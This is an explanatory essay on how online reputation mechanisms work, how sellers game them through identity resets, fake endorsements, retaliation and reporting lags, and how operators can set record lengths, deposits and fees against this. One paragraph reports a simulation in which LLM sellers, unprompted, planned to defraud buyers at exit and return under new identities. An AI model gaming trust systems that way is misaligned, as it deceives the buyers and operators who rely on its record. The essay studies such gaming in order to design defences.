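# Reputation mechanisms and the agents that learn to game them

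## How a reputation mechanism works and why agents game it

A reputation mechanism is a set of rules for collecting reports on past behaviour, turning them into a score and showing the score to people who must decide whom to trust. eBay's seller profiles are the best-known case. Driver ratings on Uber, reviews on Airbnb and the link counts behind Google's search ranking rest on the same principle. The principle is old. Most ancient and medieval communities relied on word of mouth to make trade possible before states enforced contracts, as Dellarocas points out in *The Digitization of Word of Mouth* (2003). The Internet now lets one firm record the dealings of millions of strangers and decide who may report, what they may say and what everybody else sees.

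Once a score affects how much business people get, they have a reason to find out how it works. Some respond by doing better work. Others find easier ways to get the same score, and the firm that runs the mechanism changes the rules in response.

### The parties and the score

An agent is anyone or anything that chooses among actions with different payoffs. The rated agent is the one that receives the score, such as a seller, a driver, a computer on a file-sharing network, or a program that trades on its owner's behalf. The rater reports on a dealing with that agent, and the reader consults the score before dealing with the agent. The operator, such as a marketplace or the designers of a protocol, sets the rules and changes them. One person often fills two of these roles. For example, a buyer on eBay reads a seller's score before paying and becomes a rater once the parcel arrives.

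A shared record matters most where people rarely meet twice. In five months of eBay trades that Dellarocas cites, 89% of buyer–seller pairs dealt with each other only once, so buyers seldom had their own experience of a seller to rely on.

Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, divide a reputation system into a formula, its calculation, and the dissemination of the result. The formula can be as simple as adding 1 for each good report and subtracting 1 for each bad one. Hazard and Singh (2009), in *Reputation Dynamics and Convergence*, use a more abstract description that is more useful for thinking about incentives. They reduce any mechanism to two functions. An update function takes an agent's current reputation and its latest act and returns its new reputation. A payoff function gives the reward the agent can expect from an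 act at its current reputation. An agent that knows both functions can work out how much reputation it would lose by a given act and how much money that reputation is worth.

The operator controls more than the formula. *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard* examines how finely raters may grade, what form the public profile takes, how the operator treats missing feedback and on what terms it admits new sellers. The operator has less control over the raters, since most of them are volunteers. In Dellarocas's figures, eBay buyers rated the seller in only 52.1% of the trades. Jurca and Faltings (2007) observe in *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* that a rater may prefer to keep what she has learned to herself, or may have outside reasons to lie.

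### Two jobs for one number

A reputation score can reveal an agent's hidden type, meaning a fixed quality the agent cannot readily change. It can also deter bad hidden actions, which the agent chooses afresh each time, out of the other side's sight. Economists call the first problem adverse selection and the second moral hazard. Jurca and Faltings illustrate the first with a web service. The same program handles every request, so customers' experiences differ only by chance, and past reports give a statistical estimate of what the next customer will get. Their example of the second is a barber, who is paid the same whether he takes trouble over a shave or rushes it. His effort can vary from one shave to the next, but a bad report loses him future customers, and the prospect of that loss makes him careful.

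In *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, Cabral (2005) distinguishes trust, which is expecting an agent to do something, from reputation, which is believing an agent to be something. Most writers use "reputation" for both, and most real markets involve both.

How to read the ratings depends on whether the operator wants the mechanism to sort good sellers from bad or to deter bad behavior. Of the ratings that eBay buyers left in the sample above, 99.1% were positive, 0.6% negative and 0.3% neutral. Scores that vary so little are nearly useless for sorting sellers. But the mechanism might be working well as a deterrent, since sellers who fear bad ratings behave well and give buyers little to complain about. Dellarocas mentions a less flattering explanation, that buyers kept quiet for fear of a bad rating in return. The percentages alone can't show which explanation is right, and neither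 can the usual test, which Hoffman and colleagues describe as how accurately a mechanism's scores predict the quality of future dealings. A mechanism that deterred all sellers from dishonesty would pass that test, even though its scores wouldn't help a buyer choose between them.

### Improving and gaming

Gaming a reputation mechanism means raising one's score without improving the quality that the score should reflect. For example, a seller whose buyers complain of late parcels can hire a packer, or he can mark parcels as sent the day before he posts them. Both may raise his score, but only hiring a packer gets the parcels there sooner, so only the false marking is gaming. The definition doesn't depend on the seller's motive, since he may do either to get more sales.

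The main ways to game are these:

- In cashing in a reputation, an agent uses the trust that a good record brings to profit from an act that damages the record.
- In an identity reset, which researchers also call whitewashing, an agent drops an account with a bad record and returns under a new one.
- A false endorsement is a rating or recommendation that does not report a real experience, and it often comes from false identities (Sybils), several accounts that one party secretly runs.
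- An agent that retaliates against raters punishes those who report badly on it, so that the next dissatisfied customer says nothing.
- An agent that serves the measured signal only puts its effort into whatever the score counts and takes it away from whatever the score leaves out.

Cashing in doesn't quite fit the definition, because the agent uses up a good score instead of raising it. It still counts because the agent behaved well beforehand in order to commit fraud later, and people reading the score didn't realize this. Retaliation was common enough on eBay that in 2008 the company stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers.

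Other papers list different attacks. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2007) covers whitewashing, careless or dishonest feedback, and Sybils. Hoffman and colleagues include slander, in which an agent files false bad reports about a rival. Hazard and Singh found that earlier researchers had also tested agents whose conduct changes with the value of the transaction. Hazard and Singh distrust such lists because, they argue, a designer who lists attacks by intuition will miss some. They prefer to search all the strategies open to a self-interested agent.

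### Predicting what a self-interested agent will do

Describing that search requires two terms from game theory. A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

Dellarocas uses a small auction to show why such an equilibrium can be poor. A seller can ship a bad product, which costs him nothing and is worth 1 to a buyer, or a good one, which costs him 1 and is worth 3. Buyers pay first, so the seller can then save 1 by shipping the bad product, whatever he promised. Buyers foresee this and bid 1, and the seller earns 1. If he could bind himself to ship the good product, competing buyers would bid up to 3 and he would earn 2. This better outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player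 commits first, anticipating the other's best response.

The seller in the auction cannot make a binding promise to ship good products, but a good record can serve in its place. There are two accounts of why buyers would trust that record. In the first, buyers suspect that some sellers are commitment types, agents who behave the same way whatever the payoff. An ordinary seller passes for one by shipping good products for long enough. The second account, Cabral's "bootstrap" mechanism, does not rely on this suspicion. Buyers expect honesty until somebody cheats and then stop buying, so a seller who cares enough about later sales behaves as they expect.

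The operator is also in a Stackelberg position, because it publishes a scoring rule first and agents then respond to it. The rule that best predicts behaviour on old data may do badly once agents adapt, so the operator should compare rules by how they perform after that adaptation.

An agent's discount factor, d, measures how much it cares about later sales. It is the value today of one unit of payoff next period, a number between 0 and 1. Impatience lowers it, and so does any chance that the seller will retire or the marketplace will close before the next period.

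### How agents find the profitable response

An agent can find a best response by trial and error, varying its behavior and keeping what works, or by imitating successful rivals. It doesn't need to solve any equations. Through imitation, a trick can spread among sellers who don't know why it works.

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error. In one common version, Q-learning, a program estimates what each action earns in the long run and usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally explores by trying another. *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026) simulates agents whose rate of exploration depends on their reputation. They play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both lose if both cheat. Agents with low reputations explored more and could recover by cooperating,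 while those with high reputations explored less and so avoided lapses that would have lost them their standing. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with social learning. Agents with low reputations learn mostly from their own experience, while those with high reputations give more weight to their neighbours' experience.

Learning from rewards alone is hard under a reputation mechanism, because the reward for an honest act arrives late and through other agents' opinions. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) calls this the influence attribution problem. Agents that use standard estimates of an action's return often end up always cooperating or always cheating, regardless of their partner's reputation.

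An agent that can read how a reputation score works need not wait for rewards to reveal it. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) put large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in the role of sellers in a simulated market where reputation was the only safeguard. Without any instruction to exploit the rules, every seller planned to cheat at the end of its time in the market, and 63.4% (give or take 10.4 points) planned to return under a new identity. The models mostly ignored weaknesses that offered little profit. The experimenters drew out these intentions by questioning the models in a simulation, so the figures are weak evidence of the rate of fraud in a live market. They do suggest that operators should not count on agents being slow to notice a loophole. Many operators have relied on something similar. In *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*,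 Christiano (2016) complains that many reputation systems are protected only by secret algorithms, low stakes and side information about who the bad users are.

### A seller who can cheat once

An example with a single seller shows the basic calculation. He earns 10 a period while buyers trust him and 4 a period while they distrust him. In any period when they trust him, he can cheat and earn an extra 20, but buyers then distrust him forever.

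If he stays honest, his earnings are worth 10 + 10d + 10d² + …, which adds up to 10/(1 − d). If he cheats now, he gets 30 at once and 4 in every later period, worth 30 + 4d/(1 − d). Honesty pays when the first sum is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

20 ≤ 6d/(1 − d).

The left side is the one-off gain from cheating, and the right side is the present value of the 6 a period that the seller forfeits from the next period on. Solving for d gives d ≥ 20/26, or about 0.77. At d = 0.9 the forfeited income is worth 54, more than the 20 he gains by cheating, so he stays honest. At d = 0.7 it is worth only 14, so he cheats. An honest seller faces the same choice again next period, so if he has no reason to cheat now, he has no reason to plan to cheat then.

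If d is the chance that each period will be followed by another, the seller can expect d/(1 − d) further periods, and he must expect at least three and a third to meet the condition. A seller who knows that this sale is his last expects none, so he loses nothing by cheating. The simulated sellers reasoned the same way about their own exits.

Cabral's version has the same structure. Good quality costs the seller e per period, a working product sells for 1, and buyers never return once the seller cheats. Cheating saves the seller e once but loses the profit of 1 − e in every later period, so buyers can trust the seller when the discount factor d is greater than e.

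The 6 in the example depends as much on buyers looking at the score as on the seller. Suppose d = 0.8, so that the income a cheating seller forfeits is worth 24, and suppose this loss is proportional to the share of buyers who look at the score. If half of them look, the loss is worth 12 and the seller cheats. He is honest only if at least about 83% look. Dellarocas reports a similar threshold from theory, in which reputation induces no cooperation until participation passes a minimum, and cooperation then jumps to a high level.

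The figure of 0.77 also depends on buyers always detecting the cheating and never forgetting it. If the record is limited, the seller can wait out his punishment, and with false identities he can bury the bad report under fake good ones. Because he might also return under a new name, *Tempting the Agent* (2026) considers financial penalties as a supplement to reputation.

### Settling, cycling and collapse

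When many such sellers learn at once and the operator responds, the contest can settle, so that conduct and scores stop shifting in any systematic way. It can also cycle, with cheating and enforcement rising and falling in turn. It can collapse if readers learn so little from the score that they stop acting on it, and trade then falls back to what it would be without the mechanism. In Dellarocas's auction, trade without the mechanism means bids of 1 and bad products.

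In a theoretical analysis, Dellarocas (2003), *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments*, found that a mechanism with only two grades, good and bad, can sustain a high, stable level of cooperation. But in the simulations with adaptive exploration, populations with intermediate levels of concern for reputation settled into a stable checkerboard of cooperators and cheats. *Emergence of cooperation* found that, near a critical point in the settings, the same rules could lead to either cooperation or cheating in the long run, so a population's outcome could depend on its starting state.

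Colluding accounts can deliberately cycle between good and bad behavior, which Hoffman and colleagues call an oscillation attack. The accounts split into teams. One team behaves well to build up its scores while the other cheats until its scores are too low to be useful, and then the teams switch roles. An operator watching just one team would see only agents turning bad or reforming.

Dellarocas reports a theorem by Cripps and colleagues which implies that reputations eventually collapse. If ratings contain errors and buyers see a seller's entire history, a seller who stays long enough will start to cheat occasionally, because buyers attribute a single bad report to chance. Over time the reports add up, buyers learn that he cheats, and he permanently loses his reputation. The theorem concerns one long-lived seller. A marketplace that keeps attracting new sellers could keep working while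 each seller's reputation decays, so the site's average score is a poor way to detect this failure.

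## Work out when an agent with a good record will start to cheat

Suppose buyers know which sale will be a seller's last. He has nothing to lose by cheating at that sale, so they will distrust him however he has behaved before. Honesty at the second-to-last sale therefore gains him nothing, and he cheats there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier sale, back to the first. It implies that no seller with a known finishing date can build a reputation, which is hard to reconcile with how sellers behave.

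### When the last sale is in sight

Kreps and Wilson showed in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) that this reasoning fails if there is even a small doubt about motives. In their example, a chain store faces possible rivals one after another. A rival earns nothing if it stays out, b if it enters and the store gives way, and b − 1 if it enters and the store fights, where b is between 0 and 1. The store earns 0 if it gives way, −1 if it fights, and more than 1 if the rival stays out. Fighting corresponds to honest service by a seller, since it costs money now and brings a return only by changing what the next player expects.

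If everyone is sure of these payoffs, the store never fights and every rival enters. Kreps and Wilson then let the rivals suspect that the store might be a commitment type, one that enjoys fighting and so always fights. An ordinary store now has a reason to fight early rivals, because giving way once would prove that it is ordinary. With n rivals left, the next one stays out if it gives the commitment type a probability above bⁿ. That threshold is tiny when many rivals remain, so even a very slight suspicion keeps the next one out.

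In their worked example, the suspicion starts at 1/10 and b is 1/2. With four rivals left, the threshold is 1/16, so the next rival stays out. With three left, it is 1/8, so the next rival enters. By their formula, an ordinary store then fights with probability one third and otherwise gives way. Out of 1,000 rivals, the first 997 would stay away, or the first 991 if the suspicion started at 1/1,000. An agent with a known finishing date therefore behaves well for most of its career and starts to cheat near the end. When it starts depends on how many dealings remain and hardly at all on how many it has completed.

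Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, found the same pattern when rivals suspect instead that the store may be following a simple rule, such as always fighting. Without any such suspicion, a rival that had watched the store fight every earlier entrant would still expect it to give way next time. They also found that a reputation is worth more the longer the store expects to use it and the more it values later profits.

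### How long it takes to win trust

Most marketplaces have no announced last period. For that case, Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a result that holds in every Nash equilibrium. They asked how badly a patient seller could fare if he always behaved well, without trying to work out exactly what the players do.

Suppose buyers give a probability of 1% to the seller being a commitment type who makes an effort in every period. They see everything he has done, and they trust him once they expect effort with a probability of at least one half. An ordinary seller decides to make an effort every period. By Bayes' rule, each time he does so,

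new belief = old belief ÷ the probability that buyers had given to effort,

where "belief" is the probability of the commitment type. If buyers distrusted him in that period, they had given effort a probability below one half, so their belief more than doubles. Six distrustful periods take it from 1% to above 2%, 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%. By then buyers expect effort on the strength of the commitment type alone, and a seventh doubling would take the belief past 100%. So there can be at most six distrustful periods. They need not come one after another, but the belief never falls while he keeps making an effort, so the count never starts again.

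In general, the number of distrustful periods is at most log m / log q, where m is the buyers' starting belief and q is the probability of effort at which they begin to trust. This limit grows slowly as buyers become more suspicious. If m were one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the limit would rise from six periods to 13.

The limit on periods gives a limit on lost income. In the form that Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, gives, a seller who faces at most k distrustful periods earns on average at least

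dᵏ × (income when trusted) + (1 − dᵏ) × (income when distrusted).

In the worst case, all the distrust comes at the start. In the running example, the seller earns 10 a period when trusted and 4 when distrusted. If an honest seller also earns 4 while buyers distrust him, six such periods leave him with an average of at least 7.2 at d = 0.9 and 9.6 at d = 0.99. As d approaches 1, this minimum approaches 10, the amount he would earn if he could commit to making an effort.

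This guarantee covers the seller's income, not his conduct. He can always earn this much by behaving well, so he never settles for less, but he may earn more by cheating now and then. Buyers don't have to conclude that he is a commitment type. They only have to expect him to keep making an effort, as Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 9*.

Levine and Fudenberg's result requires that buyers be able to see a seller's effort even while they distrust him. If distrust means that nobody buys, he cannot prove himself, and their result is weaker. A site can help by letting unproven sellers take small orders. The result also assumes that each buyer deals only once. A patient customer who expects to deal with the same seller many times may suspect that he will change his behaviour as soon as she starts to trust him, and no amount of earlier good behaviour rules that out.

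### Why a reputation wears out when ratings contain errors

On a real site, buyers see reports rather than the seller's actions, and an honest seller sometimes gets a bad report because a courier was late or a buyer was in a bad mood. These errors change the long-run outcome. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) proved the theorem about collapsing reputations that Dellarocas reports.

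Suppose effort produces a good report 90% of the time and cheating produces one 50% of the time. Buyers think a seller is equally likely to be a commitment type or an ordinary one. If they expect ordinary sellers to cheat half the time, they expect bad reports on 30% of an ordinary seller's dealings and 10% of a commitment type's, so one bad report cuts their belief that the seller is a commitment type from 50% to 25%. Now suppose the seller has behaved so well for so long that buyers expect even an ordinary seller to cheat only 2% of the time. They then expect bad reports on 10.8% of an ordinary seller's dealings, and one bad report lowers their belief only to 48.1%. They put it down to chance and keep buying, so the seller faces almost no penalty for cheating, which is as profitable as before.

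The proof has five steps:

1. Buyers' belief that the seller is a commitment type cannot swing about forever. As reports accumulate, it settles down.
2. If the two types produced different proportions of good reports, buyers would go on learning which one they faced. So the belief can settle above zero only if buyers expect an ordinary seller to act just like the commitment type.
3. Buyers who expect this trust the seller, and the next report will hardly change their minds.
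4. The seller can see the same reports, so he knows that he will keep their trust for a long time whatever he does next. Cheating a trusting buyer pays, so he cheats.
5. This contradicts what buyers expected in step 2. If the seller is ordinary, their belief must therefore fall to zero.

Cripps and colleagues assume that any report can follow any act, and that a long enough run of reports would reveal how often a seller cheats. They also assume that an ordinary seller whom buyers trust would prefer to act differently from the commitment type, and that buyers have a single best reply to the commitment type's conduct. The seller's type never changes, and the whole public record remains available. Under these assumptions, the result holds however patient the seller is. It doesn't hold if buyers see his acts without error and the commitment type always acts the same way, because a single lapse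 would then prove that he is ordinary, and fear of this can keep him honest forever.

The theorem is compatible with Levine and Fudenberg's because the two deal with different stretches of time. A seller's discounted income depends mostly on his early periods. At d = 0.99, the first 100 periods carry 63% of the weight. He can earn nearly the full honest income over that time and still lose his reputation later. Cripps and colleagues don't say when the loss comes, so an operator can't use their theorem to predict how many months a good seller will stay good.

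Losing the reputation doesn't have to end all trust either. In their main example, the seller earns 2 a period from trusted effort and 1 if he cheats and buyers distrust him. With the reporting errors above, a patient seller known to be ordinary can still average anything from 1 to 1.75 in equilibrium, depending on what buyers expect of him and how they react to bad reports. He could earn close to 2 while buyers were unsure of his type, but only for a time.

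Wolitzky describes two ways to restore lasting incentives, one of which is for types to change. Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson studied sellers whose type has a small, constant chance of being redrawn each period, much as a shop may get a new owner. At any date, the seller's future income then has the same guaranteed minimum as a newcomer's would if buyers started with the original belief multiplied by the chance of a change. With a 1% belief and a 1% chance, that is one in 10,000. If buyers saw acts without error, they would distrust the seller in at most 13 periods from any point onwards. Because the type may have changed, buyers can never be quite sure of what they have learned, so a seller always has some chance of recovering from a bad record and some reason to protect a good one.

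The other way is to limit the record. If old reports disappear, buyers can't accumulate enough of them to become certain about a seller, so recent conduct still matters. An operator can choose how long to show reports, but it has little control over whether sellers change their nature.

### How long a record must last to deter

The seller in the running example can cheat for a one-off gain of 20 and then loses 6 in every period of distrust. If his record clears after k periods, the loss is worth

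6(d + d² + … + dᵏ) = 6d(1 − dᵏ)/(1 − d).

At d = 0.9 this comes to 54(1 − 0.9ᵏ), which is 18.6 with four periods, so he cheats, and 22.1 with five, which is enough to deter him. Under the four-period rule he would cheat in every fifth period and sit out the four between. His income would be worth 103.5, against 100 if he were always honest.

The required length depends heavily on patience:

| Discount factor d | Shortest record that deters cheating |
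|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4 periods |
| 0.9 | 5 periods |
| 0.8 | 9 periods |
| 0.77 | 21 periods |
| 0.75 | no length is enough |

These figures assume that honest sellers never get bad reports. Suppose instead that one honest dealing in 20 draws a bad report by mistake, and that any bad report brings the full period of distrust. Sellers now gain less from honesty, because they may be punished anyway. At d = 0.9, the shortest record that deters cheating rises from five periods to seven. Honest sellers' income, which would be worth 100 without errors, is worth 88.6 under a seven-period record and 81.4 under a permanent one. A permanent record deters cheating by a wider margin than necessary, and honest sellers lose income as a result, which favours the shortest record that deters.

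A long record can also make punishment too weak if the score is an average. After 200 good ratings, one bad rating leaves a seller at 99.5%. If buyers are content with anything above 98%, he can cheat four times before they react. If the site averaged only his last 20 ratings, one bad rating would drop his score to 95%, and it would stay there through the next 19 good ratings. The operator therefore has to consider how far one bad report moves the score as well as how long the report stays on file.

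Not every fading record works, either. In *Essays on reputation and repeated games*, buyers look at past periods at random and are less likely to look at older ones. If the chance of looking fades faster than a fairly lax threshold, the seller does whatever pays best today. Trust that depends on gossip may fail for this reason, since people soon stop talking about old dealings.

### Cheating when the record clears

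The calculation for the five-period record assumes that buyers trust anyone with a clean record and that the gain from cheating is fixed at 20. In many markets, a seller can steal more from people who trust him more, because they place larger orders or pay further ahead. In *Limited records and reputation bubbles*, Liu and Skrzypacz (2014) studied such a market, in which each new buyer sees only the last few periods of the seller's conduct.

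In Wolitzky's account of their equilibrium, buyers' trust depends only on how long ago the seller last cheated. It starts low and rises after each honest period just enough to leave him indifferent between cheating now and waiting. Once his record no longer shows any cheating, he cheats as much as he can, and trust falls back to its starting level.

He never stays honest once his record is clean. One period before the record clears, he is indifferent between cheating and staying honest, so his gain from cheating equals what he would lose by going back to the bottom instead of reaching a clean record. Once the record is clean, he would lose the same amount by going back, but buyers trust him more, so he gains more by cheating than he loses.

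Liu and Skrzypacz call the rise in trust a reputation bubble. Buyers who can still see the old offence know that the seller is an ordinary one who will cheat again. They trust him anyway because they expect him to wait for a bigger gain from cheating a later buyer, who will see only a clean record. An earlier version, *Limited Records and Reputation* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2009), also derives a minimum for the seller's income that applies at any moment, whereas Levine and Fudenberg's applies only from the start. A limited record therefore preserves the seller's incentives indefinitely, but cheating keeps recurring.

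An operator can guard against this by capping how much a seller can take at once, even when his record is spotless. If the most he can gain by cheating stops growing with trust, a clean record no longer makes cheating more tempting.

### Keeping bad reports longer than good ones

A reputation score can deter cheating, and it can also sort good sellers from bad. *Memory and Markets* (Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, 2021) examines sorting in a market where a seller's quality changes by chance. In the paper's main model, sellers can't affect their quality. Buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth, then find out whether it was good and leave an honest report.

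Suppose 40% of sellers are good at any time, a good product is worth 2 to buyers, a bad one is worth nothing, and a seller needs a price of at least 1. The average product is worth only 0.8, so buyers won't pay a randomly chosen seller enough. If the site keeps all reports forever, a seller who gets a bad one can never sell again. The chance that he is now good rises back towards 40% over time but never exceeds it, so buyers never offer him enough, and he can't earn a good report without a sale. Since every good seller eventually turns bad for a while and gets a bad report, all trade eventually stops.

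Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo found that the operator can prevent this by keeping bad reports for a long but limited time and deleting good ones quickly, or never recording them. Long-lasting bad reports keep sellers who recently failed out of the group with no record. Deleting good reports leaves successful sellers in that group, which raises its average quality. Buyers are then willing to pay for a seller with no record, and their purchases produce new information. Under full disclosure, too few buyers try such sellers, because an individual buyer has little reason to take the risk for the sake of later buyers.

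Elul and Gottardi recommend nearly the opposite for credit markets, as Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo point out. They would forget defaults and keep successful repayments forever. Their borrowers choose how much effort to make, so the prospect of a fresh start can affect their behavior. In *Memory and Markets* the benefit comes from learning who is good at present. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo also extended their model to patient sellers and to sellers who can improve their quality by effort, and similar policies still worked, though under a narrower range of conditions. The case for deleting good reports quickly is strongest in a poor market, where buyers would turn down an average seller. In a good market, many rules will keep trade going.

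### Records that sellers can erase

So far the operator has decided when a report disappears, but sellers can also get reports removed. They can offer an unhappy customer a gift card to take down a review, or threaten to sue her for defamation. A seller who resets his identity clears his whole record at once. In the running example, if the seller can have a report deleted for 5, he gains 20 by cheating, pays 5 and keeps his trusted income. Any deletion price below 20 makes both the five-period rule and a permanent record useless.

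In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2023) worked out what happens when buyers know about this. Some firms in his model are honest, always supply high quality and never erase anything. The rest are opportunists who choose their quality and can erase any period's conduct from the record, which costs them less than supplying high quality. Buyers see what remains on the record, but not how much is missing or how long the firm has been in business.

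An opportunist still has a reason to build a reputation, because buyers come to trust a firm with a long enough good record completely. Yet if firms have long expected lives, his average income from the start is close to what he would earn if nobody ever trusted him. Two forces produce this result:

- Erasing a bad act lets him keep his present standing cheaply. He will pay for high quality only if each addition to his record raises his prospects quickly, so the climb to full trust can't take too long.
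- A short clean record looks suspicious, since an opportunist who has erased his bad acts would have one too. Honest firms stand out only by the length of their records, so buyers learn slowly and the climb can't be too short.

The longer firms live, the longer the records buyers expect from honest ones, and the more slowly a firm's reputation climbs. Eventually the climb would have to take both more and less than some number of periods, which is impossible. The contradiction goes away only if opportunists sometimes supply low quality and leave it on the record. Doing so shows buyers that they are opportunists, so a firm willing to do it can't have had much to lose.

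A few opportunists are enough to ruin the returns to reputation in this way. Shortening honest firms' records helps only if honest firms are common enough for buyers to trust a firm they know nothing about. Pei found that if honest firms are rarer than that, no policy on what they disclose would restore the opportunists' income.

It is harder to establish how often sellers get bad reviews erased. Pei treats the scarcity of bad reviews on eBay as suggestive evidence of erasure, but unhappy buyers not leaving reviews would explain it equally well. The model makes the remedy clearer than the size of the problem. An operator can refuse to delete reports at the seller's request, or leave a visible mark where a report was deleted. Showing the number of completed sales would help less, since many buyers leave no rating anyway.

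### Cheating before the reports arrive

Even with a permanent record, a seller can keep cheating until his first offence is reported. If reports arrive one period late, the seller in the running example can cheat twice before anyone knows. At d = 0.9, the two offences are worth 38 and the permanent distrust that follows costs him 48.6, so he stays honest. If reports arrive two periods late, he can cheat three times for 54.2 and loses only 43.7, so he cheats. With a limited record, a shorter delay can be enough to make him cheat. If reports arrive one period late, distrust has to last 15 periods to deter him, compared with five when there is no delay.

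In *Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies*, Sirur and Muller (2022) simulated an attacker who exploits this delay among 400 users. Users pass on news about him to their contacts, and each user refuses to deal with him after learning of at least five more bad dealings than good ones. If news reached everyone at once, an attacker who only cheated would succeed five times. If news travels slowly and the attacker acts fast, he can cheat each user up to five times, or 2,000 times in all.

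The order of the attacker's acts mattered a lot. When he scattered 64 good deals at random among his cheats, he gained only about 64 extra cheats, the same as without any delay. When he did all his good deals first, waited for the news to spread and then cheated as fast as he could, he came close to the maximum of 27,600. He had to wait only about as long as it took news of a single deal to reach everyone. He also had to act faster than users could talk, because otherwise their warnings reached other users before he did.

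Picking victims with few contacts helped the cheater only slightly, and not at all in networks where users had similar positions. Knowing in advance who still trusted him helped mainly at moderate speeds.

Sirur and Muller modelled networks in which users pass on news themselves, and they warn that the results may not apply directly to a central marketplace such as eBay or Amazon. They tested no defences, but they name two that follow from their findings: getting reports out sooner and limiting how fast anyone can trade. The second is easier for most marketplaces, because a site can cap the number of orders awaiting delivery but can't make a buyer review a parcel before it arrives. Sirur and Muller also describe an earlier detector by Sänger and Pernul, which looked for a jump in sales together with longer waits for ratings. This pattern occurs when a seller takes orders and withholds the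 goods.

### A procedure for choosing the record length

For example, a host on a lodging site might earn 300 a week with a good record and 180 with a bad one. He can make an extra 500 in a week by letting the same room twice. His weekly discount factor is 0.98, mostly because he has about a 2% chance of giving up the business in any week.

1. **Estimate the stakes.** The operator needs the gain G from the most profitable way to cheat, the income L lost in each period of distrust, and the discount factor d. Here G is 500 and L is 120. The operator should measure G for a host with an excellent record, who can take the most, and choose a value of d low enough to cover the less patient hosts it wants to deter.

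2. **Check that a permanent record would deter him.** It does if G ≤ Ld/(1 − d). For the host the right side is 5,880, so there is ample room. If a permanent record fails this test, no shorter one can work, and the operator needs a deposit or a penalty. The same is true of anyone who has already decided to leave.

3. **Find the shortest sufficient length.** This is the smallest whole number k for which dᵏ ≤ 1 − G(1 − d)/(Ld). For the host it is five weeks.

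4. **Allow for delay.** If guests' reports take two extra weeks to appear, he can double-let three times, for gains worth 1,470. Distrust now has to last 15 weeks.

5. **Count the cost to honest hosts.** Suppose 5% of honest weeks produce a bad report by mistake. An honest host would then have about 20 good weeks between periods of distrust. With 15 weeks of distrust each time, he would spend 43% of his life under suspicion, against 20% with five. The errors also weaken deterrence, so 15 weeks may no longer be enough. It is better to speed up the reports, cap the number of bookings in progress or require a second bad report than to keep lengthening the record.

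6. **Price the ways around it.** Getting a report removed must cost the host more than the 500 he makes by earning it. Otherwise the length of the record is irrelevant.

7. **Set separate lengths for good and bad reports.** The length worked out above applies to bad ones. If guests would avoid a host about whom they know nothing, the operator should consider deleting good reports sooner, so that hosts without a record can find customers.

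8. **Watch what happens when bad reports expire.** If hosts who have just regained a clean record cheat more often than others, they are waiting out their punishment. A longer record will space the offences further apart, but it may not stop them unless the operator also reduces what a host can take once guests trust him again.

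## Set entry costs, deposits and penalties

A bad record punishes a seller only while he keeps the account. In the running example, five periods of distrust cost him 22.1 at d = 0.9, enough to deter him from cheating for a gain of 20. But if he can open a new account and win buyers' trust in three periods, cheating costs him only 14.6. He therefore cheats and opens a new account, however long the site keeps the bad report on the old one.

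The operator can supply the missing 5.4 by charging an entry fee for every new account, or by holding a deposit that the seller forfeits if he cheats. A fee due one period after the offence has to be 6.0. The operator could instead make new accounts wait longer for trust, or let buyers trust them at once and rely only on the fee or deposit. The table shows what these choices cost an honest newcomer, compared with a site that trusted him immediately and charged nothing. It assumes that tying up money costs him 1% of the sum each period.

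| Periods before buyers trust a new account | Fee or deposit needed | Newcomer's cost with a fee | Newcomer's cost with a deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 21.6 | 16.8 |
| 5 | none | 24.6 | 24.6 |

Fees and distrust cost an honest newcomer at least as much as a returning cheat, because the site can't tell them apart. A deposit is much cheaper for the honest newcomer, who gets it back. But someone has to decide who has cheated, and mistakes are expensive. If half of all cheating goes unreported, the deposit in the three-period case has to rise from 5.4 to 25.4 to keep the cheat's expected loss at 20. If the operator then wrongly seizes the deposit in 5% of honest periods, an honest seller loses about 1.3 of his income of 10 per period.

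### Why newcomers have to pay

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (1999) proved that newcomers must bear some cost when identities are free. In their model, a site pairs its members at random each period to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If one cheats and the other cooperates, the cheater gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. If both cheat, each gets 0. Each period, some members leave and the same number join. Anyone can look up what an account has done, but nobody can tell whether a new account belongs to a new person.

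If members can't change accounts, a simple rule sustains cooperation: each member cheats anyone who broke the rule last period and cooperates with everyone else. With free accounts this rule fails, because a member can cheat and come back as a newcomer, with whom everyone cooperates. The members could instead agree that if anyone ever cheats, everyone will cheat from then on. That deters cheating without singling out newcomers, but one malicious member or one wrong keystroke ends all cooperation, and on a large site somebody makes a mistake in almost every period.

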